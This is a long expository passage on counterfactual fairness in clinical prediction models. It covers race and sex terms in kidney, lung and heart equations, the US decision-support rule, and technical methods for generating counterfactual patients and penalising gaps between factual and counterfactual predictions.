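Loi and colleagues use counterfactual fairness to state a necessary condition for discrimination. A process discriminates against someone only if it would have treated them differently, or with a different probability, had they belonged to another socially important group. They do not defend counterfactual fairness as a complete account of fairness.

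Suppose a company buys machines that only workers at least 1.75 m tall can operate, and many women lose their jobs. A woman would have been more likely to be tall enough if she had been male, so the case meets the condition. Now suppose that age alone predicts reoffending in some country, and that male and female prisoners there happen to differ in age. Parole decisions based on age will favour one sex, but changing a prisoner's sex would not change their age. Loi and colleagues conclude that this is not discrimination, though the system may be unfair for other reasons.

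A violation of counterfactual fairness does not prove discrimination. Simon, who is not Hispanic and never studied Spanish, fails a Spanish test for a job that requires the language. He would have passed had he been Hispanic, so the test violates counterfactual fairness, but the employer has not treated him unfairly. Likewise, a gap between a clinical model's factual and counterfactual predictions is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model is unfair.

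Loi and colleagues consider a sexist German employer who rejects an Italian man called Andrea because his name leads the employer to think he is a woman. They hold that the employer wrongs Andrea but does not discriminate against him, since he is not a woman. This verdict is harder to accept. By the same reasoning, a doctor who undertreats a white patient because the doctor wrongly believes the patient is Black does not discriminate against that patient. Anyone who thinks the doctor's belief is what matters will prefer a criterion based on perceived race.

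### Age, sex and race as causes of disease

Ageing damages the heart, blood vessels and kidneys in any society. About one in 20 Americans aged 80 dies within a year, compared with roughly one in 1,000 aged 25. A mortality model that was counterfactually fair with respect to age would have to give an 80-year-old woman the risk she would have had at 25.

It isn't clear who this younger patient is. She could be the same woman in the early 1970s, with the medicine of that time, or someone born 55 years later with the same genes but a different childhood, diet and vaccinations. Either way, she doesn't have the heart failure, old stroke and frailty that put the 80-year-old in danger. If the model gave both versions a risk of 0.1%, doctors would have no warning that the older woman needed closer care, and if it gave both 5%, it would badly overstate the younger woman's risk.

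Individual equalized counterfactual odds, the weaker criterion, helps less than one might expect. About 19 in 20 of the 80-year-olds will survive the year, and nearly all of those would also have survived it at 25. Because their outcomes are the same at both ages, the criterion requires their predictions to be the same too. An ordinary model cannot satisfy this, because it assigns a raised risk to many older patients who survive. A model could do so only if it predicted almost exactly who would die.

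Some scores should still ignore age. If doctors refer older patients to rehabilitation less often, regardless of how much they could benefit, a developer has good reason to remove the influence of age from a model trained on those referrals.

Sex affects disease through anatomy and hormones, and also through work, smoking and how clinicians respond to symptoms. Men generally have a higher ten-year risk of a heart attack than women of the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol. If that difference is real, a model that ignores it will leave some men without preventive drugs and give some women drugs they don't need. If part of it arises because doctors miss heart attacks in women, reporting the full difference will leave some women untreated. Patients need to know about sex differences in the disease itself, but not about those that come only from how doctors record it.

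Race has no direct biological effect comparable to ageing. Ancestry is associated with some inherited conditions, such as sickle cell disease, but a blood test detects them far more reliably than a racial category does. Much of the remaining difference in health between racial groups comes from living conditions and medical care. But equal predictions are not always in the patient's interest. Kasirzadeh and Smart note, without endorsing the practice, that race is sometimes accepted as relevant in medicine, as in prostate cancer screening. Black men have a higher risk of the disease, and a score that didn't reflect this could delay a useful test.

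### Removing race from the kidney function equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Direct measurement requires tracking how fast the body clears a substance given for the purpose, so laboratories usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the equation that US laboratories have used since 2021:

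eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Scr is the creatinine level in mg/dl. For women κ is 0.7 and α is −0.241, and for men they are 0.9 and −0.302. At age 50 with a creatinine level of 1.0, the estimate is 92 for a man and 69 for a woman.

Men have more muscle on average and produce more creatinine, so the same level indicates weaker kidneys in a woman. An attribute flip would make the equation look biased because it changes sex but keeps creatinine the same. Had this woman been a man with equally healthy kidneys, her creatinine would have been higher. The equation gives a 50-year-old man the same estimate of 69 at a level of about 1.27. The sex term corrects for this difference, much like the correction in the earlier example of missing clinic visits.

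The 2009 version of the equation also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) explain in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* that earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. Some hospitals responded to criticism of the multiplier by leaving it out. Inker and colleagues compared three equations in 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly, 579 of whom were Black: the old equation, the old equation without the multiplier, and a new one fitted without race. The table gives the median errors in ml per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface.

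| Equation using creatinine | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Refitting halved the error for Black participants but left the gap between the two groups unchanged. Without a race term, the same curve applies to both groups, so a new fit can only move error from one group to the other. Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black participants in the fitting data from 0 to 100%, which changed the error in each group but not the gap.

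Without the race multiplier, a Black patient gets the same estimate as a non-Black patient with the same creatinine level, but her own level might have been different had she not been Black. If race is associated only with creatinine production, and the causal model counts that as an effect of race, dropping an accurate multiplier moves the equation further from counterfactual fairness.

Race may also have affected the kidneys themselves. Suppose a Black woman's kidneys filter 50 ml a minute, but would have filtered 60 if poor access to care had not left her high blood pressure untreated. An accurate equation gives 50 for her and 60 for her counterfactual version, but counterfactual fairness requires the same figure for both. If that figure is 60, her doctor may prescribe a dose that her kidneys cannot clear.

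The case for removing race rests on other grounds. Inker and colleagues point out that race is a social category and that dividing everyone into Black and non-Black ignores the diversity within each group. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a national task force considered consequences for care and patients' concerns as well as accuracy, and recommended the refitted equation for all US laboratories. *CYSTATIN C* explains that the European laboratory federation instead keeps the 2009 equation without separate values for Black people. In Inker and colleagues' data, this version had the largest error for Black participants.

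A better measurement may avoid much of the dilemma. Like creatinine, cystatin C rises in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly, but its level depends much less on race. New equations that combined the two and omitted race had smaller gaps between the groups. More than 90% of their estimates in each group fell within 30% of the measured value, compared with 85% to 90% for the creatinine equations.

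### Who was reclassified

The 2021 equation raised the estimated number of Black adults with chronic kidney disease and lowered the number among everyone else. The overall estimate for US adults fell from 29.6 million to 26.9 million, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*. Inker and colleagues describe risks for both groups. Black patients may get earlier treatment, but may also receive a mistaken diagnosis or lose access to drugs that are unsafe when kidney function is low. Other patients may get a diagnosis too late or receive drugs that their kidneys cannot handle.

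The clearest benefit for Black patients was in access to kidney transplants. Candidates in the US can start accumulating waiting time once their estimated GFR falls to 20. The multiplier would raise a Black patient's estimate of 18 to 20.9, so the patient had to wait until their kidney function declined further. The national transplant network, OPTN, banned formulas that include race in July 2022. From January 2023, hospitals could backdate a Black candidate's waiting time by documenting that the old formula had given a value above 20 when a race-neutral one would have given 20 or less (SRTR, 2024). This correction amounts to an attribute flip, which is the right test here because the aim is to undo one use of the race label in one formula.

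HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports that 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. The total was 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 each, so some candidates gained far more than the median. The study HealthDay summarises, by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, covered 181,314 candidates and linked the policy to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) describes this increase as short-term. There is less evidence that the policy saved lives. According to OPTN's *6 Month Waiting Time Modification 1 Year Race Neutral eGFR Monitoring Report*, deaths on the waiting list also fell in other groups, so the policy may not explain the decline.

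### Lung function and heart disease

In lung function tests, a spirometer directly measures how much air a patient can blow out, and race affected only the expected volume that doctors compared with that reading. Older reference equations gave a lower expected volume for a Black patient than for a white patient of the same age, sex and height, so the same reading could count as normal for the Black patient and impaired for the white patient. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended reference values that ignore race.

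Suppose that polluted air and poor childhood nutrition, both more common among Black patients because of discrimination, account for the whole average difference in lung volume. A race-specific reference value then cancels the effect of race exactly. The patient and her counterfactual version get the same result, so the test is counterfactually fair, but it classes real damage to her lungs as normal. In the kidney equation, a similar correction can make the estimate more accurate if race is associated only with how much creatinine the body produces. Whether to cancel the effect of an attribute therefore depends on whether it has changed the patient's organ or only the measurement.

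The American Heart Association's 2013 equations for cardiovascular risk had separate versions for Black and white patients. Its PREVENT equations, published in 2023, omit race but still use age as an input and have separate formulas for women and men.

### The US rule on decision support tools

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It forbids health programmes that receive federal funds from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers simple formulas and flowcharts as well as machine learning. From 1 May 2025, the rule required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these attributes, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each tool.

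In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The decision left in place the duties concerning race, sex and age in these tools. The department can revise the rule, so a hospital should check the current text of 45 CFR 92.210 before relying on the 2024 version.

The 2024 text does not ban any input or require counterfactual fairness or any other numerical test. A hospital may use a kidney equation that includes age and sex, but must make reasonable efforts to reduce any risk of discrimination from it. The duty to search for tools covers those with inputs that measure a protected attribute, so it may not cover a model that omits race but uses ZIP codes. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the use of such a model.

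## How a counterfactual patient is generated

A paired penalty grows with the gap between a patient's factual and counterfactual predictions, so training needs two records for each patient, but a hospital has only the factual one. In the visits example, a single equation produced the counterfactual record, but nobody can write equations by hand for every item in the Stanford data. Developers instead train a neural network to generate the counterfactual records.

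### An autoencoder for hospital records

Pfohl and colleagues used a variational autoencoder to compress each patient's record into 128 numbers, from which the model then approximately reconstructs the record. These numbers represent the background variables U. As in the coarse causal graph described earlier, U and the sensitive attribute A produce the record X and the outcome Y.

The autoencoder has three parts:

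- The encoder reads X and A and gives a mean and a variance for each of the 128 numbers. A random draw from these normal distributions gives the patient's U. This is the abduction step.
- The record decoder reads U and A and gives a probability for every item in the record.
- The outcome decoder reads U and A and gives the probability of the outcome, such as a long stay.

Pfohl and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each pairing of an attribute (race, gender or age) with an outcome (a long stay or death in hospital). Training minimised

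The loss is 1,000 × record error + 10 × outcome error + 10,000 × D(U) + 1,000 × the sum over groups of D(U within the group).

The record and outcome errors are negative log-likelihoods. D measures how far the distribution of U across all patients is from a standard normal, the distribution assumed for U. Pfohl and colleagues chose the weights to bring all four terms to a similar size, so a larger weight does not mean that a term is more important.

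Many autoencoders use a different third term, which pulls each patient's U towards the standard normal distribution. This pull can be so strong that U carries no information about the record. D applies to all patients together, so individuals can still differ.

The last term makes the same comparison within each group. If U has the same distribution among Black patients, white patients and everyone else, nobody can tell a patient's race from U. D itself is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two samples by how similar their members are:

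D = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

Pfohl and colleagues used a Gaussian measure of similarity, for example exp(−(u − v)²/2) for two values u and v. If every value in one sample is 0 and every value in the other is 2, D is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.73. D falls to 0.24 if the second sample's values are all 0.5, and to 0 if the samples match.

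This check is weaker for small groups. Training used batches of 512 patients, and 4% of the Stanford patients are Black, so each comparison included about 20 Black patients on average. With 128 numbers per patient, a difference can easily be missed in a sample that small.

To create a counterfactual patient, the developer keeps U, changes A and runs the decoders again, which gives both a record and an outcome. In the formal version of the method, the predictor then takes the counterfactual record as input. Pfohl and colleagues instead gave their final predictor U and A, and computed the counterfactual prediction from the same U with a different A. They used the record decoder only to help train the encoder.

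This makes the procedure resemble an attribute flip applied to the 128 numbers instead of the record. It is valid only if U contains no information about the attribute. If the encoder has kept a prescribing pattern that is more common among Black patients, changing A leaves that pattern in place. A predictor that ignored A and inferred race from U would then show no gap between its factual and counterfactual predictions, so the penalty would not correct its use of race.

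The counterfactual outcome is also drawn at random, which adds noise. Suppose the outcome decoder gives some patients a 30% chance of a long stay whatever their race. For those who actually had a long stay, 70% of the draws will be short stays, even though race made no difference. Across all patients with this 30% risk, the actual and drawn outcomes differ in 42% of cases. Individual equalized counterfactual odds applies only to pairs whose outcomes match, so many patients are excluded by chance. A full abduction step would also carry over to the counterfactual whatever turned a 30% risk into an actual long stay.

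Pfohl and colleagues do not guarantee that their counterfactual patients are correct. They warn that the autoencoder could reproduce the hospital's data perfectly and still differ arbitrarily from the process that generated the data. A predictor that is fair on the autoencoder's counterfactuals could therefore be unfair in reality.

### Two causal models that fit the same data

The missing guarantee is called identification, which means that the data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for a causal quantity. Without it, collecting more records cannot narrow the possibilities to one value.

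Suppose severity U is 1, 2 or 3, and each level is equally common in both groups. In group 0, the number of recorded visits equals severity. Two different equations could describe group 1:

missed-visit model: X = U − 1

reversed model: X = 3 − U

The missed-visit model comes from the earlier example. In the reversed model, the sickest patients in group 1 have the fewest visits, perhaps because they cannot travel to a distant clinic. Both models predict that a third of group 1 has no visits, a third has one and a third has two, but they generate different counterfactual patients.

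| Recorded visits of a patient in group 1 | Counterfactual visits, missed-visit model | Counterfactual visits, reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |

The prediction X + A from the earlier example is fair only under the missed-visit model. Under the reversed model, a patient in group 1 with two visits scores 3, while the counterfactual patient scores 1.

The records of a million patients would fit both models equally well. Data can distinguish between them only with a further assumption, such as that greater severity means a longer stay in both groups. Under that assumption, the missed-visit model predicts that patients in group 1 with more visits will stay longer, while the reversed model predicts that they will leave sooner, and a hospital can check which is true.

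### A generator and a discriminator

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, criticise autoencoders because the inferred U may be correlated with the sensitive attribute and the counterfactuals are not guaranteed to be correct. Their method divides the record into covariates, which the attribute does not affect, and mediators, which it may affect, and does not estimate U. The developer has to sort the variables into these two sets but does not need to know how the mediators affect each other.

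The method uses a generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks against each other. One network, the generator, takes a patient's covariates, attribute and mediators and produces two versions of the mediators, one for each value of the attribute. The version for the patient's actual group should match the real mediators, so the reconstruction loss is the squared distance between them.

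The discriminator then receives the patient's real mediators alongside the counterfactual ones and estimates which are real. The generator is trained to make this as hard as possible. If it succeeds fully, the counterfactual mediators it produces for Black patients have the same distribution as the mediators of real white patients with the same covariates. But the counterfactual for an individual patient can still be wrong even when the distribution matches. In the visits example, the discriminator could not distinguish real mediators from those produced by a generator based on either model.

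Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues make three standard assumptions:

- Consistency: a patient's recorded mediators are the ones that follow from their actual attribute.
- Overlap: patients with any given covariates can be found in every group.
- Unconfoundedness: among patients with the same covariates, no hidden factor links the attribute to the mediators.

For a single numerical mediator, they add that it must always rise, or always fall, as one background variable rises, and must do so smoothly. They then prove that only two counterfactual values are possible. Let F_a(m) be the share of patients in group a, among those with the same covariates, whose mediator is m or lower. The counterfactual value m′ is the one for which

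F_{a′}(m′) = F_a(m) or F_{a′}(m′) = 1 − F_a(m).

The proof has two parts. First, the generator performs best against an optimal discriminator when it reproduces the other group's distribution exactly. Second, a smooth function can turn one distribution on a line into another in only two ways, by keeping everyone's order or by reversing it. A patient at the 90th percentile of her own group therefore moves to either the 90th or the 10th percentile of the other. These two outcomes correspond to the missed-visit and reversed models in the table. Which one the generator learns depends on its random starting values and training. The two values are close if the mediator varies little among similar patients.

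The proof does not extend to a full health record, because with two or more mediators there is a continuum of solutions. For example, if two laboratory results are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, a plot of the patients is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by any angle leaves its shape unchanged but gives almost every patient new results, and the discriminator cannot distinguish between the angles. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues therefore train ten generators and penalise the largest gap any of them produces, but ten generators can sample only a few of the possible solutions.

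The proof also would not apply to any single yes-or-no item, such as a diagnosis code. A code has only two values, so it cannot rise smoothly with severity, and patients with very different severities can have the same entry. Nearly all of the Stanford record consists of such items.

None of the method's tests used health data. On partly simulated law school records, where the true counterfactuals were known, it balanced accuracy and fairness better than any competitor, by as much as 30%. The competitors included a version of Pfohl and colleagues' autoencoder. But the simulated mediators contained little noise (a variance of 0.01), and the two possible counterfactuals lie close together when a mediator varies little, so real hospital records would be a harder test.

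### Hidden common causes

Unconfoundedness can fail when the data omit a common cause. Suppose patients in group 1 have one fewer visit on average, but half of this difference arises because they happen to be younger, and the data do not include age. A generator will attribute the whole difference to the group and add about one visit to the counterfactual record, when the correct average is half a visit. Age is easy to add, but other common causes may not appear in any hospital's data, and the way patients are selected into the dataset can create similar links.

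Since the data cannot show how strong a hidden cause is, one response is to assume various strengths and see how much the results change. This is called sensitivity analysis. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) apply it to hidden causes shared by two or more of the model's inputs. Their first example uses the law school data, with race as the sensitive attribute. The analysis has four steps:

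1. Fit a causal model in which the unexplained parts of the students' earlier grades and exam scores are independent, and train a counterfactually fair predictor on those parts alone, as Kusner and colleagues did.
2. Assume instead that a hidden cause makes the unexplained parts correlated, with correlation p, and refit the causal model.
3. Use the refitted model to generate each student's counterfactual record, and give it to the original predictor.
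4. Average the squared differences between the factual and counterfactual predictions, and repeat for other values of p.

An expert then has to judge which values of p are plausible.

In the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first rise came from a small error in the causal model and the second from numerical instability. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of NHS staff, where they predicted employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, again with race as the sensitive attribute.

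At every strength of confounding, the predictor was less unfair than two ordinary models, one with race as an input and one without. This comparison offers limited reassurance because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary models' unfairness by how far their predictions were from those of the supposedly fair predictor, rather than by how much they changed between a person's factual and counterfactual records.

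The NHS example has three pairs of inputs that could share a hidden cause, while the Stanford record has about 68 billion. Nobody could judge a plausible correlation for each of those, so a hospital would have to group the items first or limit the analysis to a few important ones. More recently, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, cited by Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, used neural networks for sensitivity analysis of causal fairness.

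### Averaging over uncertain graphs

Kilbertus and colleagues take the arrows in the graph as given. But ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different graphs, and experts usually agree on only a few of the arrows. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer state only what experts agree on, for example that no other variable in the data can cause race.

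An algorithm then searches for graphs that fit both the data and these restrictions. Correlations often don't determine the direction of an arrow, so a single search can produce several graphs. Valério and colleagues typically repeat the search on 100 random resamples of the data and generate a counterfactual version of each person from every graph they find. They use these versions to audit a finished model, not to train a fairer one. They report how often a prediction switches, with an interval that reflects the differences between the graphs.

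In simulated data with a sensitive attribute and two other features, the results depended heavily on the restrictions. The table shows the share of a logistic regression model's negative predictions that became positive when the sensitive attribute changed.

| Restriction on the graph | Average switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0–60% |
| The attribute comes before both features | 58% | 50–67% |
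| The attribute cannot affect one of the features | 0.4% | 0–7% |

The last two intervals are both fairly narrow, but they cannot both be right. The interval measures how closely the permitted graphs agree. If the developer has wrongly ruled out an arrow, all the graphs will share the error.

Valério and colleagues also audited three models that predict reoffending, all trained on Florida court records and none using race as an input. They required race, age and sex to come before criminal history in the graph. Depending on the model, between 27% and 42% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction had they been Black. The interval for each model was less than five percentage points wide, so uncertainty about the graph made little difference to the conclusion here.

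The method assumes no hidden common causes, while Kilbertus and colleagues assume the graph is correct. A hospital's records could violate both assumptions.

### Networks trained on simulated causal data

*FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that does not require a causal graph from the user. The network builds on TabPFN, a model for tabular data that learned from millions of simulated prediction tasks, according to *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026).

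FairPFN was trained on about 1.5 million simulated causal models. Each is a small random neural network in which a yes-or-no sensitive attribute influences some of the other variables and the outcome. Robertson and colleagues ran each one twice, once as it was and once with the attribute's outgoing connections removed. FairPFN was trained to predict the outcomes of the second run from the data of the first. To apply it to a new dataset, the user only has to indicate which column is the sensitive attribute, and FairPFN returns predictions without further training. It does not produce the counterfactual records that a paired penalty needs, so it can only be used as an alternative to one.

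Robertson and colleagues tested it on 600 simulated datasets. In 40% of them, no competing method was both fairer and more accurate, although some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. The attribute's remaining average effect on predictions was mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, and the larger errors came mainly from datasets with fewer than 250 people. On the law school data and a set of US census records, the average effect was below 0.01. The largest gap for any individual was under 0.05 in the law school data and 0.2 in the census data. To calculate these gaps, Robertson and colleagues had to assume a causal graph for each dataset.

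FairPFN does not solve the problem of identification. It approximates an average over possible causal models, in which each model's weight is proportional to

how well it fits the data × how common it was in the simulations.

The missed-visit and reversed models fit the data equally well, so the data cannot change their relative weights, and the answer depends on how often each kind of model appeared in training. A hospital that uses FairPFN still relies on causal assumptions, but they are built into a simulator, where a clinician would find them harder to dispute than an arrow in a graph.

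The network handles only one sensitive attribute, which must have two values, and it behaves like an ordinary predictor if that attribute shares causes with other variables. In the law school data, it reduced the influence of race but made the predictions more strongly correlated with sex. The tests included datasets of 100 to 10,000 people but no health records.

### Editing chest X-rays

Medical images don't list a patient's race, but software can often detect self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which human readers cannot do. A diagnostic model might therefore use race without anyone intending it. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) test for this by editing the images.

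One system first compresses an X-ray into a numerical code. A second network shifts the code to make it less informative about race. A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing random noise, then uses the shifted code to produce versions of the X-ray for an Asian, a Black and a white patient. The diagnostic model makes a prediction for each version, and a paired statistical test checks whether the predictions depend on race. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of bias.

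Ma, Quinzan and colleagues tried the test on 100 diagnostic models for each of two public X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The models looked for five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. To check the test, the researchers estimated how often each model's expected prediction stayed the same when race changed, and counted a model as biased if the figure was below 80%. They also tested 1,000 simpler models on simulated data, where the true answer was known.

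| Data | Biased models flagged | Other models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% |

Tests based on demographic parity, or on equal true positive rates, were less reliable at finding the biased models. Some flags in the last column are not mistakes, since a model just above the 80% cut-off still changes its prediction in almost a fifth of cases. The X-ray results are weaker evidence than the simulated ones. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues had no true counterfactual X-rays to compare against, so they estimated each model's bias using codes from the same image generator that the test relies on. An error in the generator could therefore affect both the test and the standard for judging it.

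They also checked the edited images directly. A classifier that distinguished real X-rays of two racial groups with an AUROC of at least 0.96 scored 0.55 to 0.59 when edited images replaced those of one group. Other classifiers, trained to tell edited X-rays from real ones, had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, not far above chance. But this second check used only healthy patients, so it does not show whether signs of disease survive the editing. If the generator erased a faint patch of fluid, a good diagnostic model's prediction should change, and the test could wrongly count that change as bias. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues recommend that radiologists examine the edited images.

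The code is supposed to preserve all signs of disease and contain no information about race, but these aims can conflict. If a disease is more common in one racial group, a code that fully records the disease must also carry some information about race. The developer must then choose whether the counterfactual patient keeps the disease, much as in an attribute flip, or has a disease risk that changes with race, as counterfactual fairness requires if race affects that risk.

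## Penalties on the gap between factual and counterfactual predictions

If a model predicts a 30% risk of a long stay for a patient and 20% for her counterfactual version, the gap is ten percentage points. A paired penalty adds such gaps to the training loss, so training favours models with smaller gaps. The main published versions differ in how they measure the gap and which pairs of records they count.

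### A tolerance and several causal models

Experts often disagree about the causal model, and a prediction that is fair under one model may be unfair under another. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, wanted a predictor that was roughly fair under every causal model the experts considered plausible.

Requiring exact fairness under all of the causal models is usually too strict. In the missed-visit model from the previous section, a patient in group 1 with no recorded visits has a counterfactual version with one visit. In the reversed model, the counterfactual version has three. A predictor that is fair under both models must therefore give the same score to patients in group 0 with one visit and with three, even though they are the least and the most ill in that group. If the counterfactual version had two visits under a third causal model, only a constant prediction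 would be fair under all three.

Russell and colleagues instead allow a tolerance, ε. The gap must be no larger than ε for any patient. If the record leaves the background variables uncertain, the gap must stay within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To train the predictor, they minimise

average prediction error + λ × sum over causal models of the average of max(0, gap − ε).

For example, for a patient in group 1 with two visits, the predictor X + A has no gap under the missed-visit model but a gap of 2 under the reversed model. With a tolerance of 0.5, this patient adds 1.5 to the penalty. Counting the patients outside the tolerance would be closer to the definition, but the count would not fall when a gap shrank from 2 to 1, and the usual training methods depend on such small improvements.

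A very large λ makes training unstable and reduces accuracy, so Russell and colleagues choose the smallest value that meets the tolerance. They tested the method on two datasets, neither of them medical. For the law school data, they used two causal models that Kusner and colleagues had proposed. They tried λ from 10⁻⁵ to 10¹⁰ and required at least 95% of people to meet the condition under both models. Prediction error rose as they tightened the tolerance. On Florida court records, where the task was to predict reoffending, even the stricter settings did clearly better than a constant prediction.

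In the reviews that the machine learning conference NIPS published with *When Worlds Collide* (2017), one referee objected that the method needs a complete set of equations for every candidate causal model, which algorithms that search for causal graphs do not supply. Another pointed out that the method does not specify how much weight to give each candidate. Because the penalty is a sum, small gaps under most of the models can offset a large gap under one, and only the final check on each model would reveal the large gap.

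### Swapping words in online comments

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) needed no causal equations because they changed the words in a comment rather than the attributes of a person. Their model estimates the probability that an online comment is toxic, meaning rude enough to drive others out of a discussion. Without a penalty, it gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability.

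Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, replaces each identity word in a training comment with another one and penalises the change in the model's logit. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the number a classifier usually computes before converting it to a probability. The loss is

prediction error + λ × average absolute difference between the two logits.

Garg and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity words for the swaps and holding out others for testing. They measured the average gap between factual and counterfactual probabilities on short, non-toxic comments from another forum.

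| Penalty weight λ | Gap for words used in training | Gap for words kept back |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The penalty almost eliminated the gap for the words it covered but reduced it much less for the other words. The AUROC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964. Similarly, if a hospital pairs records by race, the penalty may not shrink gaps between patients who speak different languages.

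A word swap is an attribute flip, so it can produce an implausible counterfactual. Garg and colleagues note that rewriting "Christians go to church" to be about Jews requires changing "church" as well as "Christians". Some swaps should also change the model's prediction. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not, and a model that must treat them alike may fail to protect gay people.

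Garg and colleagues expected such cases to be rarer among non-toxic comments, so they tried applying the penalty only to those. This made little difference, as the average gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the model had learned to represent the identity words almost identically wherever they appeared. They also examined the 83 toxic comments that the unpenalised model caught but the model with λ = 5 missed. One of the researchers judged that a swap should have changed the answer in 27 of them.

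*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) gives examples of stereotyped sentences, such as a claim that communists want to get rid of God, that become less likely when the group they name is replaced with another. A large drop in likelihood could help a developer find pairs to leave out of the penalty. For clinical notes, choosing those pairs would require medical judgement instead. Changing "woman" to "man" in a note about a breast lump should lower the predicted risk of cancer, because breast cancer is much rarer in men.

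### Pairing patients only when their outcomes match

Pfohl and colleagues adapted logit pairing to hospital records, using the autoencoder from the previous section to generate the counterfactual patients. Their loss has three terms:

prediction error for the actual patient
+ λ_CF × prediction error for the counterfactual patients
+ λ × squared difference in logits, for pairs whose outcomes match.

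The second term trains the model to predict the outcome that the autoencoder generates for each counterfactual patient. The third, the paired penalty, applies only when the actual and counterfactual outcomes are the same, as individual equalized counterfactual odds requires.

Suppose a patient had a long stay, and the model predicted a risk of 30% for her and 20% for her counterfactual version. If the counterfactual patient also had a long stay, the three terms are 1.20, 1.61 and 0.29, for a total of 3.10 when both weights are 1. If the counterfactual patient had a short stay, the second term falls to 0.22 and the third to zero, for a total of 1.43.

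The loss sums these terms over every other value of the attribute. The Stanford data have six categories of race and ethnicity, so each patient has five counterfactual versions. One category is "unknown", and changing a patient's race to it describes a difference in record-keeping. It is hard to say what else about the patient should change as a result.

The matching condition exempts fewer patients than it seems to. Among patients whose risk is 30% and whose counterfactual risk is 20%, independently drawn outcomes match 62% of the time (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8). The predictions can't depend on which pairs will match, so on average the condition reduces the penalty on these patients by only 38%. As λ grows, the gap has to close for all patients except those whose outcome would certainly have been different. With a large λ, the loss therefore enforces something close to the original 2017 definition,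 although Pfohl and colleagues designed it to enforce a weaker one. The second term counteracts this, because it lowers the loss when the model predicts a real difference in risk.

Pfohl and colleagues tried several learning rates and several values of both weights. For each λ, they kept the model with the smallest paired penalty on validation data, even if another was more accurate. In the long-stay model for race, the average unweighted penalty fell from 0.0237 at λ = 0 to 0.0001 at λ = 1, measured on counterfactual patients generated by the autoencoder itself.

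### Gaps in logits and gaps in probabilities

Measuring the gap in logits gives small differences between low risks a great deal of weight.

| Two predictions | Gap in percentage points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 1% and 2% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 9% and 11% | 2 | 0.22 |
| 50% and 67% | 17 | 0.71 |

For low risks, the gap in logits depends almost entirely on the ratio between the predictions. Doubling a low risk produces a gap of about 0.7, whether the risk started at 0.1% or 1%. Near 50%, a change of 17 percentage points produces the same gap.

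Penalising gaps in logits can be appropriate, because a patient with a 2% risk of dying is in twice as much danger as one with a 1% risk, and a penalty on percentage points would barely register the difference. But many hospitals act on a threshold. If doctors treat everyone with a risk of 10% or more, the difference between 9% and 11% decides whether a patient gets treatment, while the difference between 0.1% and 0.2% has no effect. Squaring the logit gaps, as Pfohl and colleagues do, penalises the second difference almost ten times as much as the first.

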